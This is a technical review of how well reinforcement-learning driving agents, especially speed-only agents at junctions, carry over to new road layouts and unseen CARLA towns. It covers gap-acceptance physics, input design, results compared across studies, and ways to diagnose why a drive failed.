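A car that accelerates from rest at a constant rate a covers a distance d in √(2d/a) seconds. At 2 m/s², it needs 3.9 seconds to travel 15 metres through a narrow junction and 5.0 seconds to travel 25 metres through a wide one. If oncoming cars travel at 15 m/s (54 km/h), the shortest safe gap is 58 metres at the narrow junction and 75 metres at the wide one.

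Suppose an agent trained only at the narrow junction and learned to turn whenever the nearest oncoming car is at least 58 metres away. At the wide junction, a car 60 metres away arrives after 4 seconds. By then the ego vehicle has travelled 16 metres and still has 9 to go, so it will probably be hit unless the other driver brakes. Every gap of that length was safe in training. Expressing the rule in seconds does not help, because a threshold of 3.9 seconds is too short for a turn that takes 5.0 seconds.

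In *Analyzing Knowledge Transfer in Deep Q-Networks for Autonomously Handling Multiple Intersections*, Isele, Cosgun and Fujimura (2017) trained a separate network in SUMO for each of five manoeuvres, then tested each network unchanged on the other four. Like the agent in Isele's study of blocked views, theirs chooses whether to wait or go and does not steer, but nothing blocks its view of other cars. The table gives success and collision rates, in percent, for three of the manoeuvres.

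| Test junction | Network from the one-lane left turn | Network from the six-lane crossing | Network trained at the test junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across one lane | 96.3 / 3.7 | 66.2 / 33.7 | 96.3 / 3.7 |
| Left turn across two lanes | 76.3 / 23.6 | 74.6 / 25.4 | 91.7 / 8.2 |
| Straight across six lanes | 60.7 / 39.2 | 78.5 / 21.4 | 78.5 / 21.4 |

When the network trained on the one-lane turn had to cross two lanes, its collision rate rose from 4% to 24%. The network trained on the two-lane turn crashed there in only 8% of runs, so the difficulty of that turn explains little of the rise. The transferred network also completed its successful turns faster, in 5.9 seconds instead of 6.5, as would be expected if it went too early. The extra lane added traffic as well as width. When the same network went straight across a single-lane road, a manoeuvre that was new to it but no wider,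 it succeeded in 97.2% of runs, almost as often as the network trained for that manoeuvre (97.6%).

The network trained at the six-lane crossing does not fit this explanation. At the one-lane turn, it crashed in 34% of runs, and its successful turns were quicker than those of the network trained on that turn. If it had only learned to wait for longer gaps, it should have been slow and safe. It had evidently learned something else that was specific to its own junction, possibly because of the form of its input.

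### Sight lines, bends, lanes and signals

An agent must see at least 58 metres along the oncoming lane to accept a gap of that length. If a building hides the oncoming lane beyond 40 metres, the road can look empty while a car just out of sight is 2.7 seconds away. An agent that trained only at open junctions never had to distinguish an empty road from one where a car is hidden from view.

Bends limit speed because a car going round a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. If passengers tolerate at most 3 m/s², the car can take a bend with a 50-metre radius at up to 44 km/h, but one with a 20-metre radius at only 28 km/h. The steering rule cannot slow the car, so the agent must, and it needs some information about the bend ahead to do so.

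Braking is also weaker in a bend, because the tyres share their grip between turning and slowing down. At 50 km/h on a radius of 40 metres, turning takes 4.8 m/s². If the tyres can provide 8 m/s² in total, that leaves √(8² − 4.8²) = 6.4 m/s² for braking at first. The stopping distance is then between 12 metres, the straight-road distance, and 15 metres. A bend can also make a harmless car look dangerous. Where people drive on the right, an oncoming car on a right-hand bend can be directly in front of the ego vehicle while keeping to its own lane.

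With more lanes, a car needs a longer gap to cross safely, and such gaps are rarer. In the simulations by Isele and colleagues, a new car appears in each lane with a probability of 0.2 per second. If we treat the lanes as independent, the chance that no car appears for four seconds is 0.8⁴, or 41%, with one lane, 17% with two and 0.5% with six. An agent that learned to wait until nothing is coming would hardly ever cross the six-lane road. It would need a different skill, timing its crossing so that each lane is clear when the car reaches it.

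Junction width also matters at traffic lights. Suppose a car is approaching at a steady 50 km/h when the light turns amber for 3 seconds, and it must clear the junction before the light turns red. It covers 42 metres in that time, so it can clear the 15-metre junction if it is within 27 metres of the stop line. Braking at 4 m/s², it can stop in 24 metres, so it always has a safe option. It can clear the 25-metre junction only from within 17 metres, so between 17 and 24 metres it can neither clear the junction at that speed nor stop with that braking. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, built the decision to stop or go at an amber light into the reward of agents that control only speed. An agent that learned this decision well at one junction could still get it wrong at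 a wider one.

Finally, a new town usually comes with different traffic. If oncoming cars at the 15-metre junction travel at 20 m/s instead of 15, the safe gap grows from 58 to 77 metres, slightly more than if the junction had widened to 25 metres. How readily other drivers give way also matters. Osiński, Miłoś and colleagues (2020) warn in *CARLA Real Traffic Scenarios* that an agent may exploit simulated drivers who always give way, for example by changing lanes immediately and forcing them to brake. Such an agent would be dangerous among drivers who expect it to wait.

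### Coordinates, grids and distances along the path

An agent could handle both junctions in the worked example if its input included the distance it has to travel to get clear, because it could then learn that a longer crossing needs a longer gap. Without that distance, or enough information to work it out, the two junctions look the same to the agent, and training can't teach it to tell them apart. The choice of input therefore strongly affects what the agent can carry over to a new road.

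Absolute map coordinates are the worst choice of position input for an agent that must drive on new roads. The agent can learn to brake at a particular point on one town's map, and the same coordinates in another town may not even be on a road. Placing the origin at the centre of the junction is better, because the coordinates then mean roughly the same thing at any junction of the same shape. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, do this for an agent that controls only acceleration. Its input is 20 numbers that give the position and velocity of the ego vehicle and four others relative to the centre of the junction, and does not include the width of the road. The four "layouts" they train it on are arrangements of cars at one junction, not different roads.

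The agents that Isele and colleagues moved between junctions received an 18 × 26 grid showing the cars around the junction. The 2017 paper places the grid in global coordinates, but a follow-up, *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections* (Isele and Cosgun, 2017), places a grid of the same size in local coordinates. It is therefore unclear what the grid was fixed to. In either case, a road with more lanes puts cars in cells that were always empty at a smaller junction. The network from the six-lane crossing may have had little practice with cars in the cells that matter at the one-lane turn, which could explain why it crashed so often there. Isele and colleagues note that the inputs for multi-lane manoeuvres overlap less with those for the other manoeuvres.

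Many speed-only agents, including the one in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, observe other vehicles' positions relative to the ego vehicle. These positions do not depend on the map, but they also do not describe the road. A car 30 metres ahead and 4 metres to the left could be oncoming, waiting in a turning lane, or on a street that never crosses the agent's path. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy trained on such input in a few places cannot be expected to work on roads with different geometry. They added to the input the distance to the junction, whether there is a lane on either side, and information about how the roads connect that does not depend on their exact shape. Their agent, which also changes lanes, trained at a four-way junction and then drove on a ring road with no further training and no loss of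 performance.

Another option is to measure distances along the lanes, as Kamran and colleagues did for their speed-only agent at junctions with blocked views. For each relevant vehicle, the agent receives the vehicle's speed, its distance to the area where its path crosses the ego vehicle's, and the ego vehicle's distance to that area. The researchers reason that an agent trained on a grid at four-way junctions may be unsafe at a T-junction, whereas distances along lanes mean the same thing at both, and at a roundabout. The approach needs a detailed map of every lane. Its input also has a fixed size, here five vehicles and two crossing lanes, so the agent could not observe all of a six-lane road.

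All these inputs are designed by hand. *Towards Learning Generalizable Driving Policies from Restricted Latent Representations* (2021) addresses the same problem, that a policy trained at a junction does badly on a motorway merge, but proposes to learn the input from data. A network compresses scenes from five kinds of road, including roundabouts and motorway exits, into representations that resemble each other as closely as possible, and the driving agent learns from these representations.

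### A path-based input on 13 layouts

In *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation*, Kurzer, Schörner and colleagues (2021) directly test the use of distances along the path. Their agent, a deep Q-network in SUMO, controls only speed. Every 0.4 seconds it chooses to accelerate at 3 m/s², slow down at the same rate or hold its speed. It starts 100 metres before the junction, so it must choose both its approach speed and when to cross.

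The input divides the next 50 metres of the ego vehicle's path into patches one metre long. Where another vehicle's path crosses, the first patch of the crossing contains two times:

time to occupancy = distance until the vehicle's front reaches the patch / its speed

time to vacancy = distance until its rear leaves the patch / its speed

The patch also contains the times at which the next vehicle and the ego vehicle will arrive. The software treats cars too close together to pass between as one long vehicle, so the input stays the same size however much traffic there is. The software also caps all times at 10 seconds and assumes every vehicle keeps a constant speed. A curved road and a straight one can produce the same numbers, which is why Kurzer and colleagues call the input invariant.

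They trained one agent at a junction with one lane per direction and another at a junction with three, then tested both on 13 layouts with 1,000 runs each. The other cars never braked for the agent, and near misses counted as failures. They compared the agents with a hand-written rule under which the car accelerates if it and every crossing vehicle will reach the crossing point at least 1.6 seconds apart, and otherwise slows down. The table gives success rates for some of the layouts.

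| Layout | Trained with one lane | Trained with three lanes | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing, one lane per direction | 87.4% | 85.3% | 100% |
| The same, curved | 80.4% | 83.7% | 96.0% |
| Crossing, three lanes per direction | 58.0% | 83.9% | 73.0% |
| The same, curved | 60.5% | 75.3% | 78.5% |
| Following a car | 99.2% | 91.3% | 100% |
| Following a car in slower traffic | 39.3% | 97.2% | 88.5% |
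| Average of all 13 layouts | 76.3% | 84.2% | 87.7% |

The agent trained with three lanes did nearly as well at the smaller junction as the agent trained there. At the three-lane junction, however, the agent trained with one lane had a collision or near miss in 41% of runs, compared with 11% for the agent trained there. It received familiar kinds of input at the larger junction, but this did not make up for its lack of practice with several lanes of traffic at once. An agent trained at both junctions had a collision or near miss in 14.2% of runs on average, compared with 9.6% for the one trained only with three lanes.

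Curves still affected performance in most cases, even though the input was meant to remove them. The three-lane agent lost almost 9 points on the curved version of its own junction. The largest loss in the table was unrelated to layout. The agent trained with one lane followed another car almost perfectly but failed in 61% of runs when the traffic was slower.

Kurzer and colleagues attribute the agents' success on new layouts to the input, but they did not train an agent with a different input on the same roads, so we cannot tell from their results how much it helped. Comparing their results with those of the earlier grid-based study gives some indication. Both studies used SUMO and agents that do not steer, and both moved an agent trained on six lanes to a much smaller junction. The moved agent trailed the one trained at that junction by 30 points with the grid and 2 points with the path-based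 input. The studies also differed in traffic, actions and what counted as a failure, so the input may account for only part of the difference.

The hand-written rule used much the same times and a single tuned threshold. It had the highest average of all, although it did badly on some layouts where the three-lane agent did well. Much of what transferred may therefore have come from the calculation of those times, which engineers wrote in advance, rather than from anything the network learned.

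The same study tested blocked views. The software treats the hidden part of each lane as if it contained a vehicle moving at the speed limit. When obstructions were added, the average success rate of the three-lane agent fell from 84.2% to 71.7%, but its rate of collisions and near misses also fell, from 9.6% to 7.4%. This cautious input made the agent wait, and in most of the extra failures it waited until time ran out. Training with obstructions raised the success rate to 87.5%, but it also raised the rate of collisions and near misses to 11.9%.

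### Top-down views and camera images

A top-down picture of the surroundings can show the lanes, the other cars and the width of the junction, but not the buildings. The agent still has to learn from examples how to account for a wider junction. The picture must also cover enough ground. The one Osiński and colleagues used covers about 47 by 38 metres, which is too small for the left turn in the worked example, where the agent has to see a car 58 metres away.

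Osiński and colleagues compared the top-down view with other inputs in CARLA, using traffic recorded at seven German roundabouts. Their agents controlled both steering and speed. The average success rate over three training runs was 86.2% with the top-down view, 88.6% with four cameras, and 80.5% with lidar and a front camera. They conclude that the top-down view generalises considerably better than the other inputs, but on the roundabouts the four cameras did slightly better. The test drives came from the same roundabouts as the training drives, so the comparison covers new traffic but not new layouts.

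An agent with only a camera has the hardest task, because it has to work out distances from the image, and unfamiliar buildings and textures can mislead it. In *Using Semantic Information to Improve Generalization of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Carton, Filliat and colleagues (2021) compared ways to deal with this in CARLA, testing agents in an unfamiliar environment without further training. They found that semantic information, which identifies each thing in the scene, was key to doing well there.

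The most effective method they tried was to add semantic segmentation as an auxiliary task. While learning to drive, the network also learns to label every pixel of the image as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on. This encourages it to learn features that identify a pedestrian anywhere rather than features that identify a particular street. The simulator supplies the correct labels during training, and the agent does not need them afterwards. The labels do not contain distances, though, so the agent still has to estimate the size of a gap from the image.

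### Traffic lights on the other side of the junction

An earlier agent shows how badly a camera-based policy can fail when a town has different equipment. In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained an agent in CARLA to control steering, throttle and brake using a single front camera. They first trained a vision network to label the scene and detect the state of the traffic lights, then froze it and used reinforcement learning only for the layers that choose the action. The agent won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge.

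Some CARLA towns have American-style traffic lights, which hang on the far side of the junction, and others have European ones, which stand closer to the stop line. The best agent trained only in Town 5, an American-style town, crossed about 76% of the junctions on its test routes there. It crossed 42.6% in an unfamiliar American-style town and 2.4% in an unfamiliar European-style one. An agent trained in three towns, one of them European in style, crossed 36.2% in that same American-style town and 58.4% in the European-style one, so training with both kinds of light helped only in the European-style town.

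The result is suggestive, but it cannot be attributed to the lights alone. There was only one unfamiliar town of each kind, and the towns also differed in their streets and appearance. The agent may have failed because it steered badly, since a test drive ended only when it left the road. The vision network had probably already seen European lights, because its training images came mainly from one town of each kind. If so, the problem was how the agent had learned to respond to the lights, not whether it could see them.

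An agent that controls only throttle and brake could make the same mistake if it used a camera. In an American-style town where the traffic light is 25 metres beyond the stop line, it might learn to stop when a red light is 25 metres ahead. In a European-style town, it would then stop 25 metres too early. An agent that learned in the European-style town to stop just short of the light would drive past an American stop line and stop in the crossing traffic.

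## How much worse do agents drive in unseen towns?

The drop in performance depends too heavily on the test for any single figure to be much use. Four studies from between December 2025 and August 2026 trained agents in one or two CARLA towns and tested them in others without further training. In the three that report success rates for both settings, the rates for the researchers' own agents were about 2, 12 and 51 percentage points lower in the unseen towns. All these agents steer as well as control speed, so a speed-only agent with a separate lane-keeping rule would probably avoid some of their failures.

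### Empty roads and no directions

*Dreaming Across Towns* comes closest to testing road layout alone. Its agent trained in Town05 and Town06 and was tested in Town03 and Town04, always at noon, in clear weather, with no other traffic. It received a small image from a front camera and no instructions about where to go. Each town had six fixed routes. The researchers trained each version of the agent five times, for about seven hours of simulated driving each time, and ran 60 test drives per town after each training run.

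A drive succeeded if the car came within 2 metres of the goal. It failed if the car hit something, spent one second off the road or three seconds in the wrong lane, barely moved for ten seconds, passed the goal, or ran out of time.

The best agent succeeded in 36.6% of drives in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04. The paper gives no success rates for the training towns, so we can't tell how much worse the agent drove in unseen ones. Very few of its failures were crashes. In Town03 it had 0.05 collisions per kilometre, or about one collision every 230 drives.

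### Predicting the scene and hiding the town

The agent builds on DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains the policy on drives simulated within it. The researchers added two training signals that the agent doesn't need after training.

One signal comes from predicting what the camera will show. OpenCLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, turns an image into 512 numbers that reflect its content rather than its exact pixels. The world model has to predict these numbers for the next five camera images, given the actions that the car took. For each image the loss is

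1 − cos(predicted numbers, actual numbers)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. The loss is zero when they point in the same direction. Five images cover only a quarter of a second, in which a car at the target speed of 5 m/s travels 1.25 metres. The view hardly changes in that time, so this signal probably teaches the network to recognise what is in front of the car more than to foresee what comes next.

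The other signal discourages the network from relying on features that identify the town. A small classifier tries to tell, from the network's internal summary of the scene, whether the car is in Town05 or Town06. Ordinary training would adjust the summary to help the classifier. A gradient-reversal layer flips the sign of that adjustment, so the classifier gets better at its task while the rest of the network learns to make the task harder. The strength of the reversal grows during training:

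strength = 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the share of training completed. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. With only two training towns, though, the network can hide the difference between them and still depend on something that both have and Town03 lacks.

### What each signal added

Both signals act on a side branch of the network that the policy does not use directly, but they also change the shared layers that feed the policy. The table gives success rates for the main versions of the agent.

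| Version | Town03 | Town04 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DreamerV3 | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| Standard, trained on randomly altered images | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| Standard, with the town hidden in the features that the policy uses | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| Side branch, neither signal | 10.5% | 54.7% |
| Side branch, prediction only | 12.5% | 53.4% |
| Side branch, hiding the town only | 0% | 0% |
| Side branch, both signals | 36.6% | 85.6% |

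Hiding the town without the prediction task left the agent driving at only about 1 km/h. The researchers suggest that the pressure to hide the town destroyed information the agent needed for driving, unless the prediction task preserved it. That explanation is plausible but must be incomplete, because hiding the town in the features that the policy itself uses worked well without any prediction task.

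The agent with the side branch but neither signal scored 21 points higher than the standard agent in Town04, even though the two should drive alike. As the paper describes it, the branch then receives no training and feeds nothing into the policy. Whatever caused the 21-point difference may have affected the other comparisons too. That difference is much larger than the combined agent's lead over its best rival, which was 7 points in Town03 and 3 in Town04.

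Randomly changing the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images by itself achieved 24 of the 31 points of improvement in Town03 and 47 of the 52 in Town04. Because this leaves the roads unchanged, much of the standard agent's trouble probably came from unfamiliar-looking surroundings rather than the layout, unless the agent also drove poorly where it was trained. The researchers did not combine altered images with the two new signals, so it is unclear how much the signals would add.

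The ranking also depends on the choice of routes. In Town04, the agent trained on altered images failed every drive on one route. On the other five it succeeded in 96% of drives, compared with 85% for the combined agent. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between training runs but not between sets of routes. (Its figures for the combined agent's six routes in Town03 also average 43%, not 36.6%. For the other main versions, the two ways of calculating agree to within about a point.)

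### Telling the agent where to go

Saleem and Kim (2026), in *CORAL*, also tested on empty roads, but their agent receives its route. The agent's input is 99 numbers, including its speed, the next ten points on the route, its distance from the route, the curvature of the road, the state of the next traffic light and the lidar distance to the nearest object in each of 64 directions. They trained the agent once, in Town05, using PPO. It then attempted 100 drives of 100 to 150 metres in each of eight towns.

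The agent succeeded in 99% of drives in the town where it trained. In the seven unseen towns, its success rate averaged 87% and ranged from 68% to 98%. This is much better than the result in *Dreaming Across Towns*, but the collision rate rose from 1% in the training town to an average of 11% in the unseen towns, and to 25% in Town04. The roads had no traffic, so all of these collisions were with fixed objects.

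Following a given line takes much the same skill in every town, which may be why so much of the agent's ability carried over. In Town05, where it trained, the agent did not need to detect obstacles. When Saleem and Kim removed the lidar and retrained the agent, it still succeeded in 98 of 100 drives there. They did not repeat this test in the unseen towns, where the agent crashed much more often and the lidar might have mattered.

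The agent also ran 35% of the red lights it reached. The rate was slightly higher where it had trained (40%) than on unseen layouts (34%), so new layouts don't explain the problem. Running a red light did not count as a failure, and it had no consequences because there was no cross traffic.

### Adding traffic

The lowest scores come from the test with the most traffic. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained agents in Town02 among 20 cars, 20 motorcycles, 20 bicycles and 20 pedestrians. The agents receive a top-down picture drawn from the simulator's own data (privileged input), the car's speed and the next 30 metres of the route.

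The reward is the new part of their own agent. During training, a vision-language model (a network that relates pictures to text) scores how closely the top-down picture matches "the road is clear with no car accidents" rather than a description of a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal in the camera image, a larger model examines the last few frames and describes the danger, and this description also affects the reward. None of these models runs when the trained agent drives.

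Huang and colleagues compared this agent with their earlier agent, whose reward uses only fixed sentences, and with a PPO agent whose hand-written reward favours smooth driving. On empty roads in the training town, the three agents succeeded in 70% to 90% of drives. Their success rates were 40% to 57% in the traffic they trained in, and 20% to 33% with twice as many cars. Traffic alone therefore reduced these agents' success rates in a familiar town more than a change of town reduced the success rate of Saleem and Kim's agent.

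In four unseen towns, the new agent succeeded in 5.8% of drives on average, the earlier one in 6.8% and the PPO agent in 14.3%. Each figure comes from three training runs and ten routes per town, so the agents succeeded in 7, 8 and 17 of 120 drives respectively. All three clearly did badly, but there were too few drives to rank them with much confidence.

### How often they crashed, and how hard

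Collisions increased much less than failures did. The new agent crashed in 20% of drives on the roads it trained on and 29% in the unseen towns, while its success rate fell from 57% to 6%. About two thirds of its drives in the unseen towns ended without a collision because the car got stuck or strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane.

When the new agent crashed in an unseen town, it was moving at 4.9 km/h on average, compared with about 11 km/h for each of the others. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so its crashes had about four fifths less energy. The agent drove only slightly slower overall (15.6 km/h, against 17.2 for the others), which suggests that it had usually braked before the impact. It did not crash less often than the earlier agent, which hit something in 22% of drives.

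Huang and colleagues appear to have counted training runs without crashes as 0 km/h when averaging these speeds, which slightly favours the rival agents. In Town05, for example, the earlier agent crashed once in 30 drives, and its reported average of 6.8 km/h and standard deviation of 11.7 are consistent with a single impact at about 20 km/h averaged with zeros for the crash-free runs. Leaving out those runs would widen the new agent's lead.

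### Two similar towns

In *InDRiVE* (2025), Khanzada and Kwon, who also wrote *Dreaming Across Towns*, found much smaller losses between Town01 and Town02, which are both small. The agent sees a front-camera view in which the simulator colours every pixel by type, such as road or vehicle, so unfamiliar textures can't confuse it. Between 5 and 20 other cars drive within 150 metres. The agent receives no route. It steers and chooses among three throttle settings, but its brake is fixed at zero, so it can slow down only by coasting.

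The agent first trained for 500,000 steps in Town01, where its only reward was the variance among eight small networks' predictions of what would happen next. Their predictions vary where the agent has little experience, so this reward encouraged it to explore. Episodes ended when the car crashed or left its lane, so the agent also needed some driving skill to explore for longer. It then practiced for about 17 minutes, still in Town01, with a reward for either lane following or collision avoidance.

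Before that practice, the agent succeeded in 75.7% of drives in Town01 and 73.2% in Town02. Afterwards, its success rate on lane following was 97.6% in Town01 and 93.7% in Town02, and on collision avoidance it was 96.4% and 94.8%. These are averages over five training runs. A standard DreamerV3 agent, trained for the driving task from the start, completed every lane-following drive in Town01 but failed 11% in Town02. Another agent, trained with a different curiosity reward, dropped only 0.7 points on lane following between the towns and did slightly better than the new agent in Town02, so disagreement was not the best reward in every test.

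It is unclear how an agent without a route can complete a loop of left turns and a loop of right turns in a town it has never driven in. Perhaps the junctions on the chosen loops offer few other ways to go.

Agents sometimes do better in an unseen town. In the March version of the same study, *InDRiVE*, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) counted a drive as a success if the car kept going for a set number of steps without a collision or lane violation, whether or not it reached a particular place. On collision avoidance, their agent succeeded in 66% of drives in Town01 and 83% in the unseen Town02, while a standard DreamerV3 agent succeeded in 74% and 98%. But when CARLA's developers used the same two towns in 2017, their camera-based agent's success rate on navigation fell from 14% in Town01 to 3% in Town02.

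### Longer routes and harder towns

As in the 2017 CARLA test, route length affects the gap. The agent that Saleem and Kim trained completes 99% of drives of about 125 metres where it was trained, and an average of 87% in the seven unseen towns. If failures are spread evenly along the road, those figures would fall to 92% and 46% for drives of one kilometre, and the gap would grow from 12 points to 46.

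Longer routes may also explain some of the losses that Huang and colleagues measured. On empty roads in its training town, their PPO agent finished 90% of drives and covered 195 metres on average, so those routes must be about 200 metres long. It averaged 276 metres in Town01 and 495 metres in Town04 but rarely reached the goal in either, so the routes there must be even longer. If the risk of failure per metre stays the same, an agent that completes 40% of 200-metre drives in traffic should complete at most 28% of drives in Town01 and 10% in Town04. The PPO agent completed 30% and 10%.

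This agent therefore seems to have done no worse per metre in those two towns than in the town where it trained. But the traffic may have been thinner there if Huang and colleagues put the same number of vehicles into larger towns. Route length does not explain why the PPO agent's drives ended after an average of 111 metres in Town03 and 66 metres in Town05, or why the new agent's success rate fell to 3% in Town01.

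The studies do not agree on which towns are harder to drive in, which makes it less likely that some towns simply have harder layouts. The table compares the main agents of three of the studies in the five towns for which at least two of the three report a success rate.

| Town | Saleem and Kim | *Dreaming Across Towns* | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town01 | 93% | not tested | 3% |
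| Town02 | 83% | not tested | 57% (home) |
| Town03 | 94% | 36.6% | 10% |
| Town04 | 68% | 85.6% | 7% |
| Town05 | 99% (home) | home, no score given | 3% |

Town04 was the hardest town for the agent that was given a route, but the agent without a route did much better there than in the other town where it was tested. A town's difficulty evidently depends on its map, the roads the researchers chose and the information the agent is given.

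### What counts as success

The studies also define success differently. Khanzada and Kwon ended a drive and counted it as a failure the first time the car crossed a lane marking. The best agent in *Dreaming Across Towns* crossed about ten markings per 100 metres, so it would have failed almost every drive under that rule. Saleem and Kim's agent crossed roughly one or two per drive even in the town where it was trained, and their evaluation did not end a drive for crossing a marking or leaving the route.

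Results also depend on whether the agent receives a route. Without one, an agent can drive well through a junction but fail because it took a different road from the one the researchers intended. This kind of failure is unrelated to collisions, and it is much less likely when the agent receives its route.

### Agents that control only speed

None of these measurements comes from an agent that controls only speed. On the empty roads of *Dreaming Across Towns* and *CORAL*, such an agent would have little to do except slow for bends and traffic lights, because the steering rule would do most of the driving. The December version of *InDRiVE* has traffic, but its agents cannot brake. Of the agents covered here, only those trained by Huang and colleagues and those in the March version of *InDRiVE* could both meet moving traffic in an unseen town and brake for it.

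Hossain (2023), in *Autonomous Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning in CARLA Simulation*, used a design closer to a speed-only agent, although it also changes lanes. A deep Q-network receives the positions and velocities of its own car and four others, but nothing about the shape of the road. It can speed up, slow down, carry on, or change lane to the left or right. The reward favours high speed and driving in the right-hand lanes of a fairly straight motorway.

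For agents that leave the steering to a separate rule, the closest evidence comes from tests at individual junctions. Isele and colleagues moved networks between manoeuvres, Kurzer and colleagues used 13 layouts, and Tang and colleagues tried their cautious agent in two places in CARLA. None of these tests covered a whole held-out town. The survey by Delavari and colleagues showed that there are few agents of this kind to test.

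The table compares the main agent from each of the four recent studies. The *InDRiVE* figures are the December results on collision avoidance. For studies with several unseen towns, the crash figures are averages.

| Study | Training → test towns | Input | Other traffic | Training runs | Success at home | Success away | Drives with a crash, home / away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dreaming Across Towns* | Town05, Town06 → Town03, Town04 | Camera; no route | None | 5 | Not given | 36.6%, 85.6% | Not given / under 1% |
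| Saleem and Kim | Town05 → seven others | Lidar, route, traffic lights | None | 1 | 99% | 68–98% (average 87%) | 1% / 11% |
| Huang and colleagues | Town02 → Town01, Town03, Town04, Town05 | Exact top-down picture, route | 80 road users, including pedestrians | 3 | 57% | 3–10% (average 5.8%) | 20% / 29% |
| Khanzada and Kwon | Town01 → Town02 | Camera view labelled by the simulator; no route | 5–20 cars nearby | 5 | 96.4% | 94.8% | Not given |

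## What does a failure in an unseen town show?

A lower success rate in an unseen town shows that an agent drives worse there, but not why. A failed drive can have at least five causes, and some are unrelated to braking. In a simulator, researchers can often find the cause by repeating the drive with one thing changed.

| Cause | How to repeat the drive | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
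| The agent misread the scene | Replace its perception with exact positions from the simulator | The failure disappears |
| The agent read the scene correctly but timed its action wrongly | Keep the exact positions, then shift the braking or the start of the turn | The failure remains with exact positions but disappears with different timing |
| The agent refused to move | Clear the road, or offer a gap that is certainly long enough | The car still waits |
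| The crash was physically unavoidable | Brake fully from the first moment of danger | The car still crashes |
| The steering or the route failed | Keep the agent's speeds but move the car along the correct path | The failure disappears |

A car that enters a bend too fast runs wide, but the steering test would hide the agent's mistake by forcing the car along the correct path. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the speed was reasonable for the bend.

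### Misreading and mistiming

Researchers can easily supply exact positions to a system that has a separate perception stage. A single network that turns images into pedal commands has no place to insert them, but researchers can change the roads and their appearance separately. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90% of drives in its training town, 80% on the same roads with new textures, 60% on new roads with the old textures, and 45% when both are new. Appearance alone then accounts for 10 points of the loss, layout alone for 30, and the combination for the other 5. A test in one of CARLA's ready-made towns would give only the 90% and 45% figures.

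In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker and colleagues found failures of both perception and decision-making in systems that steer as well as control speed. Two systems with cameras often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. When trucks blocked the whole road, one of them, TransFuser++, detected a vehicle but still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0 did even worse on blocked roads, where its combined score fell by 69.5%. Better perception would not have helped it, because it already receives exact positions.

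Some recorded failures are not dangerous. When stop signs had snow or stickers on them, the CARLA simulator recorded stop-sign infractions in 33% of drives by a system called SimLingo, compared with 6% when the signs were unaltered. SimLingo had stopped, but too far from the line for CARLA to count the stop.

### Was the crash avoidable?

A car doing 50 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 12 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead and the agent brakes 0.3 seconds late, the car needs 16 metres and hits the pedestrian. Repeating the drive with full braking as soon as the pedestrian steps out shows that the crash was avoidable. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, even immediate full braking is too late, but a car doing 40 km/h would have stopped in 8 metres. Whether that crash was avoidable depends on whether the agent had a reason to slow down earlier, so whoever runs the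 test has to decide when the repeat should begin.

Full braking is a poor test of whether a left turn could have been made safely, because a car that stops before the junction never crosses oncoming traffic. A better test is to have another driver attempt the same task. Gerstenecker and colleagues used a rule-based driver with exact information, and it succeeded in about 95% of the altered drives.

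*Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the problem of finding avoidable failures *bug confirmation*. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) approached this problem by counting a driving agent's failure only if a second learned agent, CaRL, completed the same case. This favours the agent under test, because a case that both agents fail is excluded even if a better driver could have completed it. CaRL itself fails in 2.5% of random cases.

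### Cars that wait

Collision rate alone is misleading because an agent that never enters the junction has no collisions and no successes. Tang and colleagues' most cautious agent came close to this when merging. Success rate alone is just as misleading. If two agents each complete 80 of 100 left turns, one may crash in the remaining 20 while the other waits until time runs out.

Reporting both rates can still hide how dangerous an agent is when it does move. Suppose an agent enters the junction in 20 of 100 drives and crashes in 4 of those 20. Its collision rate is 4%, but it crashes one in every five times it enters the junction. Drives that end early cause a similar problem. A car that leaves its lane after 50 metres never reaches the junction where it might have crashed, so bad steering can make the braking look safer. Counting collisions per junction entered, or per pedestrian encountered,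 avoids both problems.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of town

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A new town can expose some shortcuts, such as braking in response to a bus shelter instead of a pedestrian, but others work equally well in every town.

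In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker and colleagues found several shortcuts that affect speed. The planner learned from a rule-based driver that pulled out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was clear, so in the training data a car that had begun to turn always had a clear road. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees while traffic was still coming, the planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. A speed-only agent could learn a similar shortcut in left turns, although trial and error would also give it examples of turns that went wrong.

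The planner learned another shortcut for a scenario in which a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. It braked before the parked car moved, apparently because it recognised the arrangement of parked cars. CARLA times the parked car's departure by the ego vehicle's speed, so braking early delays the departure. The planner then gets closer to the parked car than it ever did in training, and within 6 metres it predicts a speed of 36 km/h and hits the car. Moving this scripted event to another town would not remove the shortcut.

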